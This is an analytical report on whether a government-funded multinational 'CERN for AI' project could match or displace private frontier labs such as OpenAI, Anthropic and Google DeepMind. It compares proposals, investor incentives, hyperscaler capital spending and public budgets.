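# Whether a public joint project could outcompete private frontier AI labs

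## What is a public joint AI project, and which companies would it compete with?

A public joint AI project is an organisation that develops its own advanced artificial intelligence (AI) with funding and oversight from several governments. People often call the idea a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states founded in 1954 to share machines too expensive for any one of them. A handful of private companies build the most capable AI. Some supporters expect a joint project to work alongside those companies. Others hope it would overtake them so clearly that they would stop trying to build the most capable systems, and some assume this could happen without any law against private development.

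### The companies at the frontier

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. A model is a very large collection of numbers (its parameters, or weights) and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output, such as a question into an answer or a bug report into corrected software. Labs find these numbers by training the model rather than writing them by hand.

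Training starts with an enormous body of text, which software splits into short fragments called tokens. The model predicts the next token, and the software measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Labs repeat this over trillions of tokens. In later phases they give the model tasks, such as mathematical problems or programming jobs, and adjust the parameters to favour whatever produced good results. The whole computation that produces a model is called a training run. Inference is running the finished model, with its parameters fixed, to answer requests or do work.

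Training and inference both use compute, the computing power of specialised chips. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and inference takes about two. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text therefore takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, and running it over T tokens of customers' work takes roughly 2 × N × T. The two amounts are equal when T is three times D. A model with enough users can pass that point, and the lab has then used more compute to run the model than to train it. The rule is crude, partly because the later phases of training have the model attempt each task many times, so a training run includes a good deal of inference.

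The difference matters for any comparison between a government's computers and a company's. Comparing a public supercomputer with everything a company runs understates the government's position, since many of the company's chips are serving customers. Comparing it with only the company's last training run overstates that position, because the figure omits the experiments that came before the run and whatever larger run the company is now preparing. A joint project with no customers could use nearly all its compute for training and experiments, but it would have no customer revenue to buy the next generation of chips.

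Most labs rely for at least some of their computing on hyperscalers, the few companies that run very large cloud data centres, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind. OpenAI grew using Microsoft's data centres, and Anthropic using those of Amazon and Google, and all three hyperscalers also invested in the labs they supplied. A joint project would therefore compete with labs backed by some of the richest firms in the world, which can pay for data centres with income from advertising, retail and office software. According to ICLE, an American law-and-economics think tank, labs and hyperscalers have signed multi-year deals for frontier computing capacity, often on a scale out of reach for smaller European buyers, who have to pay the market price.

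Besides compute, a lab needs training data, funding from customers or investors, and people who know how to run training at this scale (a small group who move between companies). Each helps bring in the others. A better model attracts customers, the revenue pays for more chips, and the chips attract researchers who want to work on the largest experiments. A joint project would start without these resources and have to use public money to acquire them.

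### What the proposals would build

People use "CERN for AI" to mean very different things. When GCSP, a security-policy centre in Geneva, held a debate on the idea, it had to ask whether the goal was a central facility, a distributed network or just a way of sharing funding. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, counted 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that had used the label. Some were for a publicly funded counterweight to commercial labs, some for an institute that tests models, and others for securing computing power for Europe or building frontier models jointly. Only some of the proposals would compete with the labs, so it helps to sort them by what they would build.

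The oldest proposal is for a research facility. *CERN for AI*, from CLAIRE, a network of European AI laboratories now called CAIRNE, traces the idea back to 2018 within the network. It calls for publicly owned computing infrastructure and research that stops short of commercial products. Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who lead the network, want the facility to copy CERN closely. In Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, they list the features behind CERN's success, including a founding treaty, exclusively public funding, and a governing body with one scientific and one political delegate from each country. They find nothing like this in the European Union's current plans. *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence*, from CESAER, an association of technical universities, also warns against diluting or repackaging the idea.

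Governments have just launched something close to this, the most concrete joint project to date. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission announced the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit lab that will practise open science and start with more than €1 billion. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes its field as research that is too long-term for venture capital and needs too much computing and engineering for universities. EFAI would not pass Hoos and Irgens's test, because private partners, including the chipmaker AMD, have pledged €800 million of support over five years. It also does not aim to compete directly with the frontier labs. Its stated aims include going "beyond large language models", the kind of model on which the labs built their business, and creating new European start-ups.

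A second group of supporters wants an institute for safety research, which would study AI systems without necessarily building any. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy think tank, names several people sympathetic to an international institute of this kind: the computer scientist Gary Marcus, Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute, and Hoos, who has called a CERN for AI a "beacon" for talent. The institute would produce things that companies have little reason to pay for, such as tests of how robust a model is, auditing tools, and datasets for detecting bias. It would probably not control the most capable systems, so it would need the labs to give it access to study them. Chatham House expects the labs to guard their data and designs unless a law makes them share. The institute might compete with the labs for researchers, but it would hardly compete with them to build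 the most capable systems.

Backers of the coalition lab, by contrast, do want it to train frontier models. The fullest European plans come from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. *Building CERN for AI* presents the lab as a response to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's call for such an institution. The lab's core mission would be to develop AI that people can trust, and it would pursue several lines of research at once. An earlier report from the think tank proposed "competitive" computing power and a budget of €35 billion over three years. The think tank would also welcome Canadian, Swiss and British partners. Most countries in such a coalition would be middle powers, states with real AI resources but no frontier lab of their own. The European Commission has taken a smaller step in the same direction. Its *Turning strategy into action* (2026) announced the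 Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to fund one project that will train a frontier model.

American versions of the coalition lab tend to put the United States in charge. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes a project modelled on Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own the world's communications satellites. Members invested capital and received service, technical information and a return, while private contractors did the engineering. The AI project would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Forethought defines as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. Forethought argues that such a project could take this form if governments chose to pursue one, without arguing that they should.

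In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, describes a growing coalition of countries and companies. Its members would first make chips and data centres secure, then work together on safety, and only then pool their resources to push AI capabilities well past the human level. Over time, the coalition would become the world's leading AI developer. Unlike the European plans, it would include the companies, so it would start with much of the staff, chips and methods that a new European lab would have to assemble while its rivals carried on working.

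The most far-reaching proposals call for a single world project. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a plan to move frontier training runs into one international facility. A separate agency would monitor countries' computing, and chip import restrictions would back up the plan. A similar plan, the Multilateral AGI Consortium or MAGIC, would give one institution the exclusive right to do high-risk AI development. Both plans would use the law to remove private labs from the competition rather than outcompete them.

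### Why some supporters want the private labs to stop

Displacement means that private labs give up frontier training because a public project exists. People who back the research facility don't need this to happen. But a public lab that only joins the others could disappoint people whose main concern is safety. They might even consider it harmful, because it would add another developer under pressure to keep up.

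Brundage sets out the argument for a single leader. Several companies now have models of similar capability. Nobody yet knows how much capability a developer must give up to make a powerful system safe, and a company that stops to find out may lose its place to one that does not. A project far ahead of everyone else could stop without losing its place. Its lead would also reduce the temptation to cut corners, because a small rival could not catch up even by skipping every precaution.

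The plan depends on the size of the project's lead. Brundage accepts that outside companies and countries would limit how long the project could slow down. A joint lab that only drew level with the private ones would gain almost none of the extra time that the plan is meant to provide. Brundage also raises a problem that he does not claim to settle. If some danger begins at a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to design a biological weapon, a lab two years behind would still reach it two years later, so the lead would only give time to prepare defences.

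Other motives concern who controls AI development. Brundage argues that everyone bears the risk of superhuman AI, so neither a company working for profit nor a government pursuing its own interests should develop the most dangerous systems alone. Hogarth's case for an international institution also rests on removing the profit motive. The Centre for Future Generations makes the more modest claim that a public lab would escape the pressure to "release or perish" and could try research that commercial labs neglect. A public lab could do this without displacing private labs, but they would go on releasing models as before.

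### What could go wrong

The most common worry is bureaucracy. Brundage says the project could become a huge, ineffective bureaucracy, and suggests planning in advance how to wind it down. If many governments vote on decisions, they may settle for whatever the most reluctant member will accept. Public AI, a group that promotes publicly run AI, looked at state-funded models such as Sweden's GPT-SW3, Singapore's SEA-LION and Spain's Salamandra. It found labs that had access to some of the world's most powerful supercomputers but struggled with administrative constraints, fear of legal trouble and a lack of people who could make a product. Their models went largely unused. These were mostly national efforts, far smaller than a coalition lab would be, so they are better evidence of how public institutions behave than of what a very large budget could buy. Chatham House adds that big scientific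 collaborations often run late and over budget. CERN's largest collider took more than 10,000 scientists and engineers a decade to build. Building AI computing capacity should be faster, because a data centre can grow by adding more of the same chips.

Concentrated power is the more serious objection, at least if the project succeeds, because whoever directs the only frontier developer has no rival to check them. In response, Brundage proposes keeping the machines in one place but sharing decisions about them widely, through public input on how the AI should behave and broad sign-off on the most serious decisions. CERN and early Intelsat offer two models for sharing control. CERN gives each member state one vote. In early Intelsat, the United States held about 60% of the votes, but important decisions also needed support from some of its allies. Both arrangements protect members from one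 another but do little for countries outside the project, or for citizens who distrust all the governments in it.

Displacing private companies might also slow innovation. Brundage observes that one company's published advances fairly often surprise the others, and argues that they should pool their knowledge, since each seems to know things the others don't. But this could also be a reason to keep the companies separate, because they learned different things by working separately, and a merger would pool that knowledge once but end the separate work that produced it. Brundage seems aware of this problem and does not want the project to replace private companies entirely, or to make things such as chips if private firms make them better.

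How much these hopes and fears matter depends on whether a joint project could get ahead. The single world project avoids competition by making its rivals illegal. Brundage's coalition avoids much of it by persuading rivals to join, with one company committing 1% of its compute, another matching it, and the first then raising its share to 3%. A coalition lab that begins outside the industry has neither advantage, so it would have to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the companies behind them. In a comment on the newsletter Silicon Continent, a co-author of a "CERN for AI" proposal said they had moved away from the idea of a publicly funded effort to compete directly with labs at the frontier.

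## What would count as outcompeting the private labs?

Outcompeting the private labs could mean any of five things. A joint project could match the best private model once, take the lead and hold it, build a lead long enough that it could slow down and still stay ahead, win the labs' customers and revenue, or make the labs stop frontier training. Only the last would displace the labs, because a project could achieve the other four while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind went on training larger models every year.

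### How to measure each result

Matching the frontier is the easiest standard to check. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one index of capability. A project would match the frontier if its model scored as high as the best private one. If it scored lower, its lag would be the number of months since a private model first reached that score. For comparison, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

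Matching the private labs' best model once would soon lose its value. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days from March 2023, but 17 models led between the end of that run and June 2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. In *The Moonshot*, an essay on what middle powers would need to build a frontier lab, Leicht (2026) expects that reaching the frontier would help them for about three months.

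The length of a lead is the number of months in a row that the project's best model beats everyone else's. The seven-week figure understates how long a lab can stay in front, because a leading model is often replaced by a newer one from the same lab. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days in late 2024, and OpenAI's o1 then led for 98, so the company was ahead for more than six months. The index also counts any rise in the top score, however small, as a change of leader.

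Share of compute gives some idea of whether a lead can last. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives rough estimates in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the performance of the chips in use. At the end of 2025, the five largest frontier developers together used about 6.1 million. OpenAI, the largest user, accounted for about 1.7 million, or a little over a quarter. A joint project would have needed as much compute as all five combined to hold half of the new total. Its share of all the world's AI chips would be a poorer guide, because Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI.

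The project can pause and stay ahead only if its lead is longer than the pause. If rivals are eight months behind and keep working at the same pace, the project can stop for six months to test a model and still be two months ahead. But rivals could speed up by copying the project's methods or stealing its model, so the project would need a margin.

Share of revenue is the obvious measure of success with customers, but it can differ sharply from share of use. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between many providers' models, all came from Chinese companies. Yet Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. A project that gave its models away would have no share of revenue, so the better measure would be how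 much the labs' revenue fell.

The clearest sign of displacement would be that private labs' largest training runs stopped growing. One could also count the independent frontier training runs outside the project, but the count depends on the definition of "frontier." Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* uses the term for models in the top 10 by training compute when they are released. That ranking always has ten places, however little the largest runs grow, so the useful number is how many of the new models entering it come from private labs. The European Union's AI Act, as Epoch AI notes, uses a fixed threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations, which more companies can pass as chips improve without being near the frontier. Comparing private runs with the project's isn't enough either. If the project trained a model with ten times the compute of any other, every private lab would look small beside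 it even if none had scaled back.

### Does the project need a monopoly?

Forethought, which proposed the Intelsat model, wants much more than a competitive public lab. Its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a work-in-progress note from January 2026, tentatively favours an international project and argues that most of the gains depend on two features. One is a monopoly on developing AGI, either de jure (the law forbids anyone else to develop it) or de facto (nobody else can keep up, or wants to). The other is safeguards to keep the leading country from becoming a dictatorship.

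Even a short monopoly would let the developer pause for a few months at a time, which the author thinks could be hugely valuable. The project could also hold back dangerous uses of AI while pursuing others, and would find it easier to protect its models from theft.

To get "decisively ahead", the project would fund training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than would otherwise happen. One or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, would do the work under contract, and the size of the runs would help to attract them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a lab needs 12 × ln(k) / ln(4) months to multiply its compute by k, which suggests a lead of roughly 10 months for runs 3 times larger and 20 months for runs 10 times larger.

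Those are leads in compute, and a lab with better methods could close the gap in capability sooner. The project would also have to maintain the same multiple for each new generation of models. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if trends continue, and doubts that governments would easily put $1 trillion into one project, let alone $10 trillion. The author would therefore like the larger runs to start fairly soon, accepting that they would bring AGI closer in exchange for more control over its development, including the ability to stop.

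Forethought's plan combines a very large project with legal restrictions on training elsewhere. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, and the draft treaty would require the project's approval for any training run above 10^27 operations, a limit that could change over time. Countries that refused to comply would lose AI-related trade. Forethought leaves open whether the project's large runs would make private labs stop without the ban.

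The value of a monopoly depends on how fast AI improves once it can do AI research. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AGI leads quickly to far more capable systems and gives the first project an overwhelming advantage. If bottlenecks slow that process, competitors may soon catch up. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* explains why its author has become more hesitant about such a project since writing the January note. The speed-up now seems more likely to be muted, and commercial incentives might be enough to make AI safe. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* weighs the reduction in racing under a monopoly against the concentration of power, and considers whether competition might sometimes push developers to be safer.

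Other supporters set a lower bar. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford's AI governance initiative, argues that a partnership of middle powers "need not dominate the frontier" to have influence. It could raise its members' productivity, strengthen their armed forces and give them more weight in negotiations over AI rules. By working responsibly, it could also attract researchers and so put pressure on other developers to do the same. Even a partnership that never reached the frontier would leave behind datasets, infrastructure and skilled people.

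Abecassis and colleagues still want frontier-competitive models, because they think nothing less would free members from dependence on American or Chinese systems. Leicht is more critical of models that fall short of the frontier. He argues that a second-rate substitute will not help if the United States restricts access to its best models, and that if access stays open, countries would do better to buy American models and spend their money on using them well.

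Abecassis and colleagues want a project to provide independence, so their partnership could succeed completely even if every private lab carried on. Forethought instead wants a project to provide time to manage the risks, which would require it to have a lead.

### When would a private lab stop?

A lab needs someone to pay for its next generation of models, whether that is a venture fund, the stock market or a parent company. An investor who cares only about the expected return will pay if

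chance of remaining competitive × value of success > cost.

The cost includes only the investor's future spending, because the investor can't recover money already spent. The value of success is what the business would be worth if the lab stayed competitive.

Suppose the next generation costs $100 billion, success would be worth $400 billion, and the lab has a 50% chance of remaining competitive. The expected value is $200 billion, twice the cost, so the investor pays. The investor would stop only if the chance fell below 25% (100 divided by 400). The table shows four ways a joint project could change the decision. All figures here and in the table are invented.

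| What the project does | Chance | Value ($bn) | Cost ($bn) | Chance × value ($bn) | Investor's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 400 | 100 | 200 | Continue |
| Builds better models | 20% | 400 | 100 | 80 | Stop |
| Cuts prices or releases models free | 50% | 150 | 100 | 75 | Stop |
| Outbids the lab for inputs | 50% | 400 | 220 | 200 | Stop |
| Deters investors in advance | 40% | 240 | 100 | 96 | Stop |

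The public project's better models reduce a private lab's chance of success. In the example, the project has to lower that chance a great deal, because a fall from 50% to 30% would still leave the lab with an expected value of $120 billion.

Low prices reduce what a lab can earn from a successful model, since few customers will pay much when a similar one is free. Chinese developers already put some of this pressure on American labs. Fortune describes their models as competitive on capability and far cheaper, and *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) finds that government support played a substantial role in China's open-weight models. Even so, cheap models a few months behind the frontier have evidently not removed the incentive to invest. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and August,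 according to Epoch AI (2026).

Releasing a frontier model for free would be a harsher test, somewhat like the public Human Genome Project's decision to publish its data while a private rival sold access. It could also backfire, because rivals could build on the free model instead of starting from scratch, which would lower their costs and raise their chance of keeping up. A project that published its best model would also give up the control that Forethought wants a monopoly to have over dangerous uses.

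Outbidding means buying so many chips, sites or researchers that private labs have to pay far more for their own. The project would pay the higher prices too, and the effect would fade if suppliers expanded.

The project could deter investors before it had trained anything. If investors believed that governments would keep paying until the project led, they might lower their estimates of both the lab's chances and the value of its success. In the example, moderate cuts to both are enough to deter them. But investors would have to be firmly convinced, and they might not be if the project's members could withdraw at the next budget. Public spending can also attract private money, for instance from firms that expect contracts or useful discoveries.

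A ban on private frontier labs would reduce their chance of remaining competitive to zero, however valuable success might be. Without a ban, a public project would have to keep the expected value of investing in a private frontier lab below the cost for every investor able to fund one.

### Why labs might carry on from behind

An investor in a lab is buying years of future profits, so a lead that looks temporary may change little. Suppose the project's lead costs the lab $80 billion in sales but leaves its chance of remaining competitive at 50%. Success is now worth $320 billion, so the expected value is $160 billion and the investor still pays. Something similar happened after GPT-4, which led for almost a year while Anthropic kept investing, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in March 2024. However, frontier training was much cheaper then, and investors might be more wary of a leader funded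 by several governments.

Growth in the market would make labs harder to displace. If success were worth $800 billion and the cost stayed at $100 billion, the lab would need only a 12.5% chance of success to break even, and the better public models in the table would no longer be enough to stop it. If the cost also doubled, the lab would again need a 25% chance.

A lab can also keep its customers after losing the lead. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an investment analyst's note, estimates that benchmark leads have a half-life of 6 to 12 months, but argues that the cost of switching supplier does not fade in the same way. It gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which customers have built into their systems for testing and releasing software. Other buyers may care most about reliability or knowledge of a particular field. Abecassis and colleagues see unmet demand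 for reliable AI as an opening for a public partnership, but a private lab that had fallen behind the partnership could also try to meet that demand.

Specialised demand might keep a private lab in business without keeping it at the frontier. Suppose a lab can serve a niche worth $60 billion by spending $30 billion on smaller models, with an 80% chance of success. The expected value is $48 billion, which exceeds the cost, so the business makes sense. But the lab would then be a fast follower, a developer that stays a steady distance behind the frontier at lower cost. The public project would have displaced it from frontier training without putting it out of business.

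Leicht doubts that companies near the frontier see a business case for being second-best, and points out that Elon Musk's xAI now rents computing power to Anthropic. Epoch AI lists Google as another customer of the same data centres. A joint project that drove out only the weakest lab might likewise leave the strongest ones with more compute, because they could rent its chips.

Some backers also have reasons other than model sales to keep investing. China's leading AI firms earn part of their return indirectly, through cloud services and advertising, and Meituan, a food-delivery company, has trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Alphabet could likewise keep paying for Google DeepMind's training after an outside investor would have stopped, if it also values success as a way to protect its search and cloud businesses.

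## How much money could governments bring against private AI spending?

The four largest hyperscalers together expect to spend about $730 billion on capital projects in 2026, while Europe's newest joint AI lab starts with a little over €1 billion. A joint project may not need to match the hyperscalers' spending, because they build for millions of cloud customers as well as for frontier labs. It might also get much more than €1 billion, as governments have raised far more when they thought a problem urgent enough.

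### What the hyperscalers spend

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres, chips and power equipment. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up what four companies told investors in October they expected to spend in 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. The total is $720–740 billion, up from a forecast of about $640 billion in January. The companies have told investors to expect higher spending in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely.

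In the third quarter of 2026, the four spent over $210 billion by this count, 84% more than a year earlier. Other counts can be lower, mainly because they leave out finance leases. Under a finance lease, a company makes regular payments to use equipment for most of its working life, so accountants treat it much like a purchase on credit. Fitzgerald includes Amazon's finance leases, which bring its spending for the quarter to $78.7 billion, while Amazon's own guidance covers only cash spending. Jointly owned data centres are also hard to count. Meta owns 20% of projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will lease the finished sites. Fitzgerald isn't sure whether even Meta's 20% will appear in its reported capital expenditure.

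Counts also differ in which companies they include. TrendForce, a market research firm, adds Oracle and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu to the four. According to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, TrendForce expects the nine to spend $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027. It has raised its forecast for growth in 2027 from 50% to 60%.

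All these totals overstate the spending a joint project would have to compete with. Amazon's total includes warehouses and delivery equipment. Its cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the third quarter's $78.7 billion, and if that share held all year, about $77 billion of Amazon's guidance would go to the rest of the company. Much of the other spending, at Amazon and elsewhere, pays for ordinary cloud services or inference. Some also buys assets that will last for decades. About 35% of Google's technical spending in the quarter went on data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years and will house several generations of chips.

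### What one frontier lab spends

A project meant only to match the frontier would need to keep up with one lab, so a lab's compute bill is a fairer comparison. Anthropic disclosed its bill in the prospectus for its 2026 share sale. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that compute cost the company $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion. At that rate, a year of compute would cost $22.4 billion, about 3% of the hyperscalers' capital expenditure. The two amounts overlap because Anthropic rents chips from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and its payments help them recover what they spent.

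OpenAI's spending seems to be of the same order. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites audited accounts for 2025 that the journalist Ed Zitron made public. According to the accounts, OpenAI had costs of $34 billion, more than twice its revenue. Close to half of those costs, or around $17 billion, went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute, though some of that may have been for things other than compute.

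If half of the $22.4 billion went to training and experiments rather than to serving customers, a joint project would have needed about $11 billion a year to match Anthropic's research spending in mid-2026, which a group of rich countries could easily afford.

Anthropic's spending on compute is growing quickly, however. It has committed to spend between $542 billion and $567 billion on compute and infrastructure, under contracts, some of which last 20 years. Its deals with SpaceX, which owns xAI, are worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, or about $33 billion a year. Under another programme, Anthropic Direct, it leases computing capacity from partners who find the sites and power and run the data centres, for $125.2 billion over five years, or $25 billion a year. While both are running, they could cost about two and a half times what Anthropic was paying for all its compute in mid-2026.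 A government that sized its project to match Anthropic's 2026 spending would probably be well behind by the time its data centres opened.

### What governments have offered so far

EFAI, the European lab launched on 2 December, should begin work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Most of its cash comes from the €800 million that companies have pledged over five years. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) and Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) both describe a combination of this private money and public computing time.

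The public contribution may still be larger. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), which AI agents wrote from a French news report, puts it at 100 million GPU hours a year. A GPU hour is one AI chip running for one hour, so this equals about 11,400 chips running day and night. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that would be worth $200 million a year, slightly more than the companies' average of €160 million ($182 million).

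France, Germany and the Commission had planned to launch a European Frontier AI Initiative in the first quarter of 2026, and the Centre for Future Generations expected it to be the best-funded non-profit AI initiative in the world. If EFAI is the same project under a new name, it launched at least eight months late.

The European Union has offered more for data centres. In July 2026 the Commission invited bids to build up to seven AI gigafactories, each with at least 100,000 advanced chips. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) reports that €10 billion would come from public funds and that the Commission hoped to attract another €20 billion from private investors. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) reports that firm commitments came to only about €1 billion when bidding opened. The gigafactories would serve European AI developers in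 general, so a joint project would get only a share of them unless governments reserved the machines for it.

Some of Europe's larger totals are mostly promises. In February 2025 the Commission announced InvestAI, a €200 billion programme, of which €150 billion would come from private sources. When the computing magazine Communications of the ACM asked about the private share, a spokeswoman for the industry group behind it said investors "stand ready to activate €150 billion" and gave no further details. Science|Business reported that around the same time Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called a separate €10 billion for AI factories, the smaller centres attached to Europe's supercomputers, "the largest public investment in AI in the world". The four hyperscalers now spend that much in about six days. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* counts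 only about 30 further projects that companies brought to the Paris summit where EFAI launched, worth just over €3 billion in total.

### What a competitor might cost

None of this money would pay for a lab that competes directly with OpenAI or Anthropic. The European plan for a coalition lab would fund one, with a budget of €30–35 billion over three years. The Centre for Future Generations justifies public money partly by citing Mario Draghi's report on the European economy, which found that investment was scattered and venture capital underdeveloped. It argues that if European investors can't finance a frontier lab, governments will have to. The co-author who turned away from direct competition in the comment on Silicon Continent had worked on this plan.

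The budget averages $11–13 billion a year, a little over half of Anthropic's compute bill in mid-2026. It would have looked more competitive when the think tank proposed it. The four hyperscalers' capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 alone equalled 84% of their total for 2024.

Leicht's estimate for a middle-power lab is $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year, roughly ten times the European plan.

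The table gives these budgets per year, spreading the money for EFAI and the gigafactories over five years. It assumes an exchange rate of $1.14 to the euro and an annual gross domestic product (GDP) of about $32 trillion for the United States, $22 trillion for the European Union, and $17 trillion for France, Germany, Canada, Japan and South Korea together, which stand in for Leicht's coalition. The last two rows show what the United States would spend in 2026 at the peak-year shares of GDP it spent on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and on the Apollo Moon programme.

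| Spending | $bn a year | Share of GDP | Hyperscalers' spending as a multiple of it | Its size as a multiple of Anthropic's compute bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four hyperscalers, 2026 | 720–740 | 2.3% (US) | 1 | 33 |
| Anthropic's compute, mid-2026 rate | 22 | 0.07% (US) | 33 | 1 |
| Leicht's frontier lab | 125 | 0.7% (five middle powers) | 6 | 5.6 |
| European coalition lab | 11–13 | 0.05–0.06% (EU) | 55–64 | 0.5–0.6 |
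| EU gigafactories, public and private | 7 | 0.03% (EU) | 107 | 0.3 |
| EFAI | 0.2 | 0.001% (EU) | 3,200 | 0.01 |
| Manhattan Project at its peak | 128 | 0.4% (US) | 6 | 5.7 |
| Apollo at its peak | 256 | 0.8% (US) | 3 | 11 |

Private spending now exceeds the peaks of both projects as a share of the American economy. That would be true even if only half of the hyperscalers' spending were for AI, since half would still be 1.1% of GDP. Some of the spending takes place outside the United States, but not enough to change the comparison. The private sector has already spent the equivalent of several Manhattan Projects, although people who call for a "Manhattan Project for AI" usually have in mind an effort beyond anything the private sector would attempt.

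Government funding looks larger when compared with a single lab's spending. Leicht's budget is more than five times Anthropic's compute bill in mid-2026, so it could plausibly match the frontier and might go further. Forethought wants training runs 3 to 10 times larger than would otherwise happen. If half of Anthropic's compute goes to research, multiplying that half by 3 to 10 would cost $34–112 billion a year. Leicht's budget would cover this only if the labs stopped growing. Anthropic is also a low baseline, since OpenAI was already using more compute at the end of 2025. The budget would also have to pay for staff, buildings and everything else a new lab lacks.

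The European coalition lab is in a weaker position. It could perhaps match what Anthropic spent on research in mid-2026 if it put nearly all of its money into compute, but it could not fund a long lead.

### Could governments afford more?

Rich countries could borrow $500 billion. Borrowing that much over four years would add about 3% of GDP to the public debt of the five middle powers in the table, and interest at 4% would then cost them $20 billion a year. They and their allies have borrowed on this scale before. In March 2020 the US Congress passed a pandemic relief law worth about $2 trillion. The European Union agreed the same year to borrow jointly for NextGenerationEU, a recovery programme of about €800 billion. In 2022 Germany alone announced a €200 billion package to protect households and companies from rising energy prices, and in 2025 it created a €500 billion infrastructure fund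 to be spent over 12 years.

Even Leicht's budget looks affordable next to those programmes. But the crisis packages paid for things voters could see and mostly wanted, such as wages during a lockdown or lower heating bills, and much of the money stayed in the country that borrowed it. A frontier lab would spend much of its budget on imported hardware. Stan makes this point about the gigafactories, whose chips will still come from America. A French or Canadian finance minister would have to defend years of borrowing for foreign equipment to build something a private company already sells.

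Some possible members also have much less room to borrow than others. Japan's public debt is more than 200% of GDP and France's is above 110%, while Germany's is below 70%. EU rules are meant to keep government deficits under 3% of GDP, and France has been well over that limit. European governments have also promised large increases in defence spending, which would compete with the project for money. A coalition might therefore depend heavily on a few less indebted members, who would probably expect more control in return.

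The EU's existing budget could not pay for Leicht's lab, the larger of the two plans. The budget is roughly €190 billion a year, and most of it goes to farmers, poorer regions and other established programmes. The European coalition lab would take about 6% of it, and Leicht's lab would take more than half. Leicht's lab would need national contributions or a new round of joint borrowing, and every EU member would have to agree to the borrowing.

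Annual budget votes are another problem, because a frontier lab needs to order chips and power equipment years ahead and a parliament can cut the project's funding in any year. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, after spending about $2 billion on it. Governments can reduce this risk by signing a treaty with fixed contributions, as CERN's members did, or by borrowing most of the money at the start. Either would make the project more credible to suppliers and more worrying to investors in private labs, but would take time to negotiate.

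The European Commission announced its AI gigafactories in February 2025 and opened the bidding 17 months later, before anyone had ordered the chips. If private spending grew by 60% a year during such a delay, as TrendForce expects for the nine companies it tracks in 2027, a fixed public budget would lose about 60% of its size relative to private spending in two years.

### Can private companies keep spending like this?

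Private spending has limits too, and the hyperscalers are getting closer to them. The four companies' combined free cash flow, which is the cash they generate minus their capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion in the 12 months to September 2025 to $62 billion in the following 12 months, according to Fitzgerald. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google and Meta each had negative free cash flow. Google's shortfall was $9.1 billion, partly because of a European Commission fine and the cost of stocking chips to sell to customers.

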